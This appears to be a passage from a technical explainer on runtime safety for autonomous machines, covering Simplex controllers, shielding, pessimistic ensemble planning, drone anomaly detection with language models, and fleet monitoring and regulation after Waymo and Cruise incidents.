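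The calculation depends on how much harm a failure does. All the failures were simulated robots running out of time, so nothing broke and nobody was hurt. If a failure could injure someone, the benefit of stopping early would far exceed 0.23 resets, and an operator could reasonably accept many more false alarms. This holds only if stopping prevents the harm, as it usually did for the arm with the large box but often did not for the moving one. *Body and Soul* (2026) mentions a study in which Soddy and colleagues predicted another robot model's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably raised its success rate.

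## What a system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something different. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers plan the response before deployment, defining the immediate action after an alert, a way to assess the alert's impact and the steps to correct its cause. The immediate action is the fallback, and every kind of fallback depends on assumptions about the situation.

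| Response | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Slow down | The danger shrinks with speed, or the extra time is useful |
| Stop | The machine is stable at rest, in a place where it can safely stand |
| Return to an earlier position | The way back is clear, and going back undoes the problem |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can recover from the current state |
| Plan for the worst case | At least one of the system's models rates the dangerous plan badly |
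| Ask a person | Somebody is free, can see enough and answers in time |

Slowing down helps a great deal on a road because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Stopping suits a warehouse robot in an empty aisle, but an aeroplane that stopped in flight would fall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

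Robot arms commonly respond to an alarm by returning to a safe position. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a method that does this as soon as the arm stalls, without first diagnosing the cause, because the delay may cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the machine.

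They built one for a real pendulum whose pole has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. The high-performance controller was a small neural network that learned in simulation, earning a reward for every step in which the pole stayed up. The safe controller was a standard formula from control theory. The state x consists of two angles and two speeds of rotation, and the monitor calculates an instability index from it:

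V = xᵀPx

The researchers chose the matrix P so that the safe controller should be able to rebalance the pole from any state with V below 1. The monitor switches to the safe controller when V reaches 1 and switches back only when V falls below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

In a simplified version that tracks only the pole's tilt in degrees and its falling speed in degrees per second, V could be (tilt/10)² + (speed/50)². A tilt of 6 degrees at rest gives V = 0.36, so the neural network stays in control. The same tilt with the pole falling at 45 degrees per second gives V = 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17, so the monitor switches away from the network. The network gets control back once the pole is, for example, at rest within about 3 degrees of upright.

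The real monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. It also checked that new commands kept arriving, because the network ran on a less predictable operating system and could respond late. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability. The safe controller took over and steadied the pole, and then the network resumed control.

A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict V one step ahead, since one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also tested the edge of the region in simulation, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5 percent, and the safe controller recovered from every state they tested.

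The monitor decides when to switch based on whether the safe controller can still cope, whether the disturbance is a strange push or an ordinary wobble. This check depends on the physics the monitor assumes. In the icy-road example, suppose the obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the safe controller brakes fully. On a dry road, the car can stop in time from up to 16.6 m/s, so a monitor that assumes dry asphalt would allow 15 m/s. On the ice, the limit is 8.9 m/s, and that monitor would switch too late. A detector that recognised the ice beforehand could set the monitor to use the lower limit.

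In the classic Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control to the neural network and retrains it after its mistakes. Its examples include an obstacle-avoiding rover and an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, this method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex as its basis for safety during operation, aiming to limit what a learned controller may do because fully verifying it is infeasible.

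### Shielding as a rival to detection

A shield checks every action against a safety rule, whether or not anything unusual is happening. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Examples are "the water level never falls below 1 litre" and "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds".
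2. They write a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. It may leave out detail, but it has to allow for everything the real environment could do.
3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes its worst move. It works out the states from which the agent can obey the rule for ever.
4. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of those states.

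The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or after the agent and replace an unsafe choice.

A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened that a detector could flag. Suppose the car is on a grid, can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then moves at the new speed. If it brakes hard from a speed of 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then 0, so it needs more than 3 cells of room when it starts braking.

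With 7 cells left, the shield lets the car keep its speed of 3, because that leaves 4 cells. It forbids speeding up to 4, because that would leave only 3 cells and braking from a speed of 4 takes 6. With 6 cells left at a speed of 3, the shield allows only braking.

Shielding has advantages over an alarm. It acts in familiar danger, such as a child at the kerb, where a novelty detector may register nothing. It would also have stopped the robot in the moved-shelf story without anyone recognising that the shelf was in the wrong place, provided that the robot's sensors detected the shelf and the rule was never to touch an obstacle. The guarantee also covers training, when a learning agent makes most of its mistakes, and it doesn't depend on how the policy works. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a shield as a system that treats the policy as a black box and interferes only when a violation would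 otherwise be certain.

A shield is limited because someone has to write its rule and its model. If ice lets the car on the grid lose speed only on every second step, braking from 3 can take 9 cells. A shield with the dry-road model would let the car keep its speed 7 cells from the cliff, and the car would go over. A model that allows for ice prevents this, but it also slows the car on dry days. The rule also has to cover the danger. "Never enter deep water" protects a car only if its software can judge depth, and it is hard to write a rule about the current scene that captures an instruction from a police officer who is no longer visible.

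A shield protects against dangers that engineers could describe in advance, and a detector can show when the shield's model no longer fits the environment.

### Planning for the most pessimistic model

Robust imitative planning uses uncertainty to choose the action itself. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of K models on recordings of expert driving. Given a scene x, each model q_k estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a particular path y. The planner then looks for the path with the best worst score:

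y* = argmax over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) ]

The last term favours paths that end near the goal G. Without the minimum, this is ordinary imitation, in which the car follows one model's prediction of what an expert would do.

Suppose a car trained on ordinary junctions reaches its first roundabout and compares two paths. The table gives invented log-likelihoods, where values nearer zero mean driving more like an expert's.

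| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| Slowly around it | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The first path scores higher under two of the three models and on average. The worst-case rule chooses the second path because no model assigns it a very low probability.

The models' disagreement about a path also serves as an alarm:

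u(y) = variance of log q_k(y | x) over the K models

In an extended version of Filos and colleagues' method, the car asks a human driver for help when the variance of its chosen path exceeds a threshold. In one example, the variance is 12.7 for the path across the island and zero for the path around it. The car follows the human's path and uses it to update its models, so it should need less help in similar scenes. Filos and colleagues also mention switching to a safe policy instead of asking.

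To test the method, they created CARNOVEL, a set of scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. All the systems learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, which had no roundabouts, hills or oddly angled turns. The test scenes had these features, and the systems had to reach a destination without breaking a traffic rule. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with ten attempts per route.

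| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

A planner that trusted the most optimistic of its models did badly, so having several models didn't help by itself. Pessimism did about as well as averaging, with differences that were small compared with the uncertainty in the results. Even the best planner failed on more than half of its roundabout attempts.

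For each method, Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the method's uncertainty 4 seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not. At 15 m/s, a car travels 60 metres in 4 seconds, which is just enough to stop even on the ice in the earlier example.

However, the planner would probably have missed that ice. Models trained only on dry roads would make similar predictions, so the worst score would be as wrong as the average.

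The requests for help also had an unrealistic advantage, because the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available and never needs time to look around. The success rate on the hardest scenes rose with more demonstrations from the autopilot. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many demonstrations and may forget old skills as it learns new ones.

In a simpler version, the car chose from 64 typical paths instead of working out a new one. This was 20 times faster and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but it was no use in unfamiliar ones, where the manoeuvre needed may not be among the 64.

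### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

A novelty detector can be fast, but it can't tell a harmless surprise from a dangerous one. A language model often can, but it may take seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined the two and changed the robot's planning so that it could afford to wait. Their main example is a delivery drone:

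1. Before deployment, the developers describe normal scenes in text, such as "a bicycle on the ground". A small language model turns each description into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system stores them.
2. In flight, an object detector describes the current scene, and the system compares its embedding e with every stored one, e₁ to e_N. The score is s = −max over i of (e · eᵢ)/(‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖), so it is high when nothing similar is on record.
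3. If s exceeds the level that 95 percent of normal scenes stay below, the drone sends the description to a large language model. The model replies either that the drone can carry on or that it should use one of several recovery regions, such as an empty field.
4. While it waits for the reply, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach all the recovery regions that were available when the alarm came.

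The last step works because the drone constantly plans a recovery path to each available region along with its normal path, even when nothing is wrong. The recovery paths are identical for the first K steps, where K is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to respond, and then separate. In practice, the drone slows down to keep the recovery regions within reach.

Sinha and colleagues proved that if a recovery path exists at the start, at least one will exist throughout the flight. They also proved that the drone will take at most T + 1 steps after the alarm to reach the region the language model chooses, where T is the length of the plan. The proof assumes that the drone moves as its model predicts, that the language model's reply arrives within K steps and that the recovery regions are safe.

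In 500 simulated flights with a planning length of 4 seconds and a waiting time of 1.5 seconds, the drone reached the chosen region every time. An earlier planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after the language model replied succeeded in 15 percent. The choice of region still depended on the language model. In a separate test with written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 recognised 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10 percent of the harmless ones.

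On a real drone, detecting objects and computing an embedding took about 0.05 seconds in total. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average, twice the wait assumed in the simulation. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, in which a car at a constant 15 m/s would travel 283 metres. The drone used GPT-3.5, which correctly let it land after an unfamiliar keyboard triggered the alarm.

In simulated driving, a version of the fast detector that used images directly caught 86 percent of the anomalies and flagged 5 percent of normal scenes. When its stored images came only from routes that never passed the staged anomalies, false alarms rose to 57 percent of normal scenes, because the detector mistook unfamiliar streets for anomalies. A version that used text descriptions did not have this problem.

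### Successors to the two-speed monitor

Some of the same researchers later criticised the fixed recovery regions, because a car park that an engineer has marked as a landing site may have people in it when the alarm comes. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) therefore made the drone look for suitable places as it flew. Their system, FORTRESS, runs its slow steps during normal flight. A vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to search the camera image for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". A language model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list ways things could go wrong, such as high temperature or being near a person.

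The steps that remain after an alarm are quick. The drone checks whether the objects near each point on a possible route are closer in meaning to one of the listed dangers than normal scenes are. This check takes about 0.01 seconds, and planning a safe route takes about 1.3 seconds. The check can allow a ladder but reject a person on a ladder. If the planner finds no safe route to one landing place, it tries another.

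On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe scenes ranged from 66 to 90 percent, depending on which of three embedding models was used. Engineers still have to write the descriptions of suitable places. The danger zones have a fixed size, and FORTRESS doesn't handle a robot that is already failing, such as one in the middle of a collision.

*RC-NF* (2026) describes a detector for robot arms that learns how the arm and the objects in its task normally move together. It does not have to wait for a language model and, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, raises an alarm in under a tenth of a second. The arm can then return to an earlier position or plan the task again.

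A better response can make the same alarm more useful. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had alarms trigger a scripted retreat, the monitors' extra cost was 3 to 13 times lower than when the robot arm stopped and restarted the task. On the two strongest policies, even the retreat did not clearly beat leaving the robot alone. The retreat could also do harm. With one deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failed runs had a moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded, while 41 had a moment from which retreating probably would have.

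### "Stop when unsure" on the road

A simple rule for a driverless car would be to stop whenever it is unsure. Three incidents test that rule.

In the San Antonio flood of April 2026, the Waymo car detected the water but only slowed down. The road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA. Slowing down makes sense when visibility is poor or the car is unsure about an object, because it gives the car time to find out more. In the flood, it only delayed the car's arrival at the hazard, because the depth of the water didn't depend on the car's speed.

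Stopping before the water would have been better, but a stationary car on a fast road in heavy rain is also a hazard to the traffic behind it. A safer fallback would have been to turn off earlier or avoid the road. Waymo's immediate remedy, on the same day, was to use weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if flooding on faster roads was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

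In the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the fallback itself caused injury. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car braked but hit her as well, and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h).

In January 2024, Cruise published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on its investigation for the company, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. Cruise's cars moved out of traffic after minor side impacts. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise's recall filing of November 2023, which covered 950 cars, described the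 defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary. The updated software keeps the car in place after such a crash.

After the collision, the car pulled over with a person underneath it. A rule to stop when unsure would have worked here if "stop" had meant staying in place. Pulling over is normally better because it clears the lane for other traffic and emergency vehicles, but it assumes that nobody is under the car. The car chose its fallback based on the same wrong assessment of the collision that had made a fallback necessary, and a general alarm that something was wrong would not have corrected that assessment.

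Stopping caused problems during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost electricity and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

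Asking a person works while requests are rare and independent. Suppose that 20 remote workers each need a minute to answer a request from a driverless car. They can handle 15 requests a minute with little delay. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by 5 every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. Even a small excess over capacity can therefore cause long delays, and a power cut can create one because it affects many junctions at once.

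The stopped cars then became obstacles, and in some pictures robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first or moving several together. That may be difficult when remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It plans to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of questions, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo says it introduced out of caution during its early deployment. The change seems reasonable for a situation that the cars had handled thousands of times in one day.

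### Safe from the state the alarm finds

The incidents and the two planning designs point to the same condition. Let F be the set of states from which a fallback avoids harm. If the alarm comes at time t_d and the fallback takes effect after a delay δ, it works only if

s(t_d + δ) is in F

where s is the real state of the world, including anything the sensors miss. For Cruise's pullover, F excluded any state with a person under the car. For Waymo's slowing down, it excluded a road that led into deep water. Stopping at a dark junction was in F for one car on its own but not for many cars on the same streets.

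F is specific to one fallback, so a system with several fallbacks has more chances to satisfy the condition, provided it can tell which one applies. For example, the robot arm that could only freeze might have saved more of the sliding boxes if it had also been able to catch them.

A system can also always stay inside F during normal operation. The Simplex monitor does this for one safe controller, and Sinha and colleagues' drone does it by always keeping a recovery path available. This makes the system slower in ordinary conditions. To be safe on ice at any moment, the car in the earlier example would have to approach a 20-metre gap at no more than 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), even in summer, which few passengers would accept. Developers are more likely to set the limit for normal roads and lower it when the temperature drops or the wheels begin to slip. The detector then has to report the ice while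 the car can still slow down gently, before it needs more grip than the ice provides.

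## Monitoring a whole fleet after deployment

The fallbacks in the previous section protect one machine from an immediate problem. A company that runs thousands of identical cars can also learn from one car's mistake and update the others before they repeat it. Its monitoring works on three timescales.

Onboard software can react within fractions of a second. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Nobody outside the car could have responded in time. But the onboard software relies only on its own sensors, maps and training, and it may not raise an alarm when it misreads a scene.

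Remote staff take seconds to minutes to respond. They can combine a car's report with a call from the police, a notice of roadworks or similar reports from other cars, as in the San Francisco power cut. They are too slow for an emergency, because at 65 mph (105 km/h) a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to look at a screen and decide. They may not look at all if the car doesn't ask for help.

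Reviewing the whole fleet takes days to weeks, and it can find faults too rare to show up in one car's record. According to Rivers' account of a recall filing, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November 2026. The company was giving about half a million rides a week, so this happened roughly once every 260,000 rides. If its 4,488 cars split the rides equally, each one would make this mistake about once in 45 years.

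### Why one car's mistake is a warning about the others

If a human driver misses a closure sign, the next driver will probably still notice it, because people are distracted at different moments. Cars that run the same software don't make mistakes independently in this way, as in the earlier example of ice across a whole city.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the software misreads a particular lane closure. If it does, each arriving car enters the closed lane with a probability of 90 percent. If it doesn't, a car enters only through some one-off glitch, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Before any car arrives, the chance that it will enter is about 0.9 percent. Once one car has entered, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the software is at fault:

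P(fault | entry) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

The chance that the next car will enter is now about 89 percent. These numbers are invented, but the jump is large for any plausible numbers that make one-off glitches much rarer than shared faults.

A fleet operator should respond to the first confirmed entry into a coned-off work zone. Waiting for three flags in a row makes sense for a noisy detector on one car, but a confirmed entry is not a false alarm, and waiting for the third would let two more cars drive among the road workers.

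### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Closed lanes were therefore a foreseen problem.

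The table combines Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with press accounts of the autumn's events. The last column counts time from the first entry in each group, using 1 October as the start of the third group.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a Phoenix work zone | 0 |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix | 8 |
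| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review | 9 |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | 0 |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving | 1 |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 21 |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software | 29 |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways | 38 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries | 0 to 36 |
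| 9 November | Three more entries | 39 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways | 41 |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles | 49 |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. The review began nine days after the first entry. If Waymo had restricted freeway driving in Phoenix on 12 April, it would have prevented the five entries of 19 April. Once the review began, the committee restricted freeway driving there until Waymo had put in place measures to improve how well the cars detected closures.

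Those measures did not prevent the seven entries in the Bay Area four weeks later, when cars drove between the cones into a closed lane next to their own. This time the committee met within a day, which was fast for a fleet review but too late to help the seven cars, since they all made the mistake on the same date. Only an alert that spread between cars within minutes could have prevented some of the entries.

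People on the scene can notice such a mistake almost at once. Elliot Slade, a passenger who rode through a Bay Area construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up while police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A call from him or the police could have warned remote staff long before a committee met.

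Waymo gave two causes for the entries. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better detector could help with the first cause, but the second comes from how the car weighs one danger against another. A car could recognise every cone and still drive between them to avoid merging traffic.

The recall in June covered 3,871 vehicles, every Waymo car capable of driving on freeways without a human. The new software improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Slowing down is a better fallback here than it was at the flooded road, because a slower car gives workers more time to get out of the way and does less damage if it hits something. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let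 remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. The earlier date may refer to cars without passengers. On either date, Waymo's cars drove on freeways for at least two months before the next entries in the published chronology. Entries then resumed at nearly the old pace, with 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, against 13 in the 38 days to 18 May. The rate per mile may have fallen, because Waymo had expanded its freeway service in the meantime, adding Austin in September, but the fix was plainly incomplete. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it against one form of a trap and then found that it lost to another.

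*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) reports that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, presumably among the eight entries up to 6 November. If Waymo had stopped all freeway driving on 6 November, as promptly as it had acted in May, it would have prevented the three entries of 9 November. It would probably also have prevented an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers, and that the patrol had no contact with the company about the incident.

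California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ended driverless freeway driving in the state on 11 November. It called Waymo's operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the entries continued after earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too. The ban is certain to prevent further entries in California while it lasts, which no software update has done, but it makes journeys longer for some riders. The recall that followed, numbered 26E086, covers fifth- and sixth-generation cars. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

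### A fault that came with an update

The software updates a company uses to correct thousands of cars can also introduce a new fault in all of them at once. Waymo described such a case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

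A detector of unfamiliar scenes would have flagged little, since a stopped school bus is an ordinary sight. A detector fitted to the previous release might have detected that the cars were leaving too soon, but one refitted to the new release could have learned the early departures as normal.

Waymo found the fault by reviewing the fleet, because the rate of such events had risen. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. In October, engineers investigating the increase identified the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first case, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 79 days after the first case, when every car already had the update.

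Sending the update to a few cars at a time delayed it for the rest but limited the harm a new mistake in the update could do. A temporary restriction would have protected children sooner. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stay off the road while pupils were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

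The district had reason to doubt the correction. School police told Fox Business that on 1 December a Waymo passed a stopped bus while pupils were boarding, after the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

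In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The remedy therefore did not stop the behaviour, but the rate may still have fallen, because the update was finished almost a year ago and only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

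### Crash rates and near misses

Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports both figures alongside the ban. The figures are compatible with the ban because a crash rate measures average harm per mile, while reports of incidents involving closed lanes and school buses count occasions when harm could easily have followed.

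An average over all miles can hide a problem on some of them. Suppose that 5 percent of a fleet's miles are on freeways, that injury crashes are as frequent per mile there as elsewhere, and that the freeway rate then doubles. The overall rate rises by only 5 percent. If the fleet previously had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, it now has 81 percent fewer, a change few people would notice.

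A rate and a count can also move in opposite directions. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If crashes triple and miles quadruple, the rate falls by a quarter. The rate helps a passenger choose between a Waymo and another taxi, but a city needs the count to plan for ambulances and blocked junctions.

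Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven entries of the autumn. That is reassuring only up to a point. If each entry has a probability q of ending in a collision, and the entries are independent, the probability of eleven entries without one is

(1 − q)¹¹

If the collision risk q were about 0.24 per entry, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all eleven entries were harmless. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that high, and also with one close to zero. Road workers have no car body to protect them, so the DMV had good reason to act before the risk was known more precisely.

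The best objection to the ban is that it may push riders into cars driven by people. If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, this could cause more injuries than the closed-lane entries would have. But the published figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, so they don't establish the size of its advantage on freeways. The ban also doesn't affect Waymo's service on city streets, where most of its record comes from.

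Waymo's figures are comparisons made by a company with a stake in the result. The other evidence is biased toward incidents that outsiders observed. Police and schools documented the school-bus cases in Austin with video, but a similar case on a street without cameras might have appeared only in the company's own data.

### What the rules require

Recalls in this field seldom require a car to go back to a garage. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report the defect, its history and the remedy to NHTSA. If it has no remedy yet, as with the flood recall, it must amend the report later. Waymo reported the June recall four days after its Safety Board decided on it (NHTSA, 2026), but 62 days after the first entry in Phoenix. It had voluntarily restricted driving much sooner. The recall's main contribution to safety is a public record that lets regulators check later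 whether the remedy worked.

Crash reporting is faster. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. After the collision with the child in Santa Monica, Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. A typical report gives the time, the speed, the injuries and whether the automated system was in control. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one such report, about a collision at 11 mph. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that drives through a work zone and hits nothing.

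California closed part of this gap in April 2026. Its new rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that become immobilised, along with the miles driven, which turn counts into rates. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), several other provisions concern the middle timescale:

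- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message.
- Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather.

Some of these provisions take effect in stages. The two-minute limit is also useful outside emergencies, because a company that can clear its cars from a zone that quickly could keep them out of a lane closure after the first car enters it. The DMV's power to restrict where cars drive allowed it to act against freeway driving alone.

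The rules also require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and as many without one, before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars. Testing on that scale can reveal common faults, but a fault that appears once in a million miles has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 50,000 miles. Such a fault will probably be found only after deployment, if at all.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Under the standard, developers should classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. They should also keep monitoring the system in use to find hazards they missed, assess the risk and correct the system. The standard has no legal force by itself and leaves much of the detail to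 developers, such as how many entries into closed lanes should halt a fleet.

Before Waymo's driverless cars can return to California's freeways, the company has to give the DMV evidence that they safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If it relied on ordinary driving, the fleet would need nearly 8 million rides without entering a closed lane, or about 16 weeks of normal service, to show with 95 percent confidence that such entries had become ten times rarer than in the autumn. Driverless service on freeways is banned in the meantime, and the small number of cars Waymo is testing there with specialists behind the wheel will meet few closures by chance. The company will probably have to seek out closures, stage them on closed roads or simulate them, and the simulations will include only the cones, signs and police manoeuvres that its engineers think to add.
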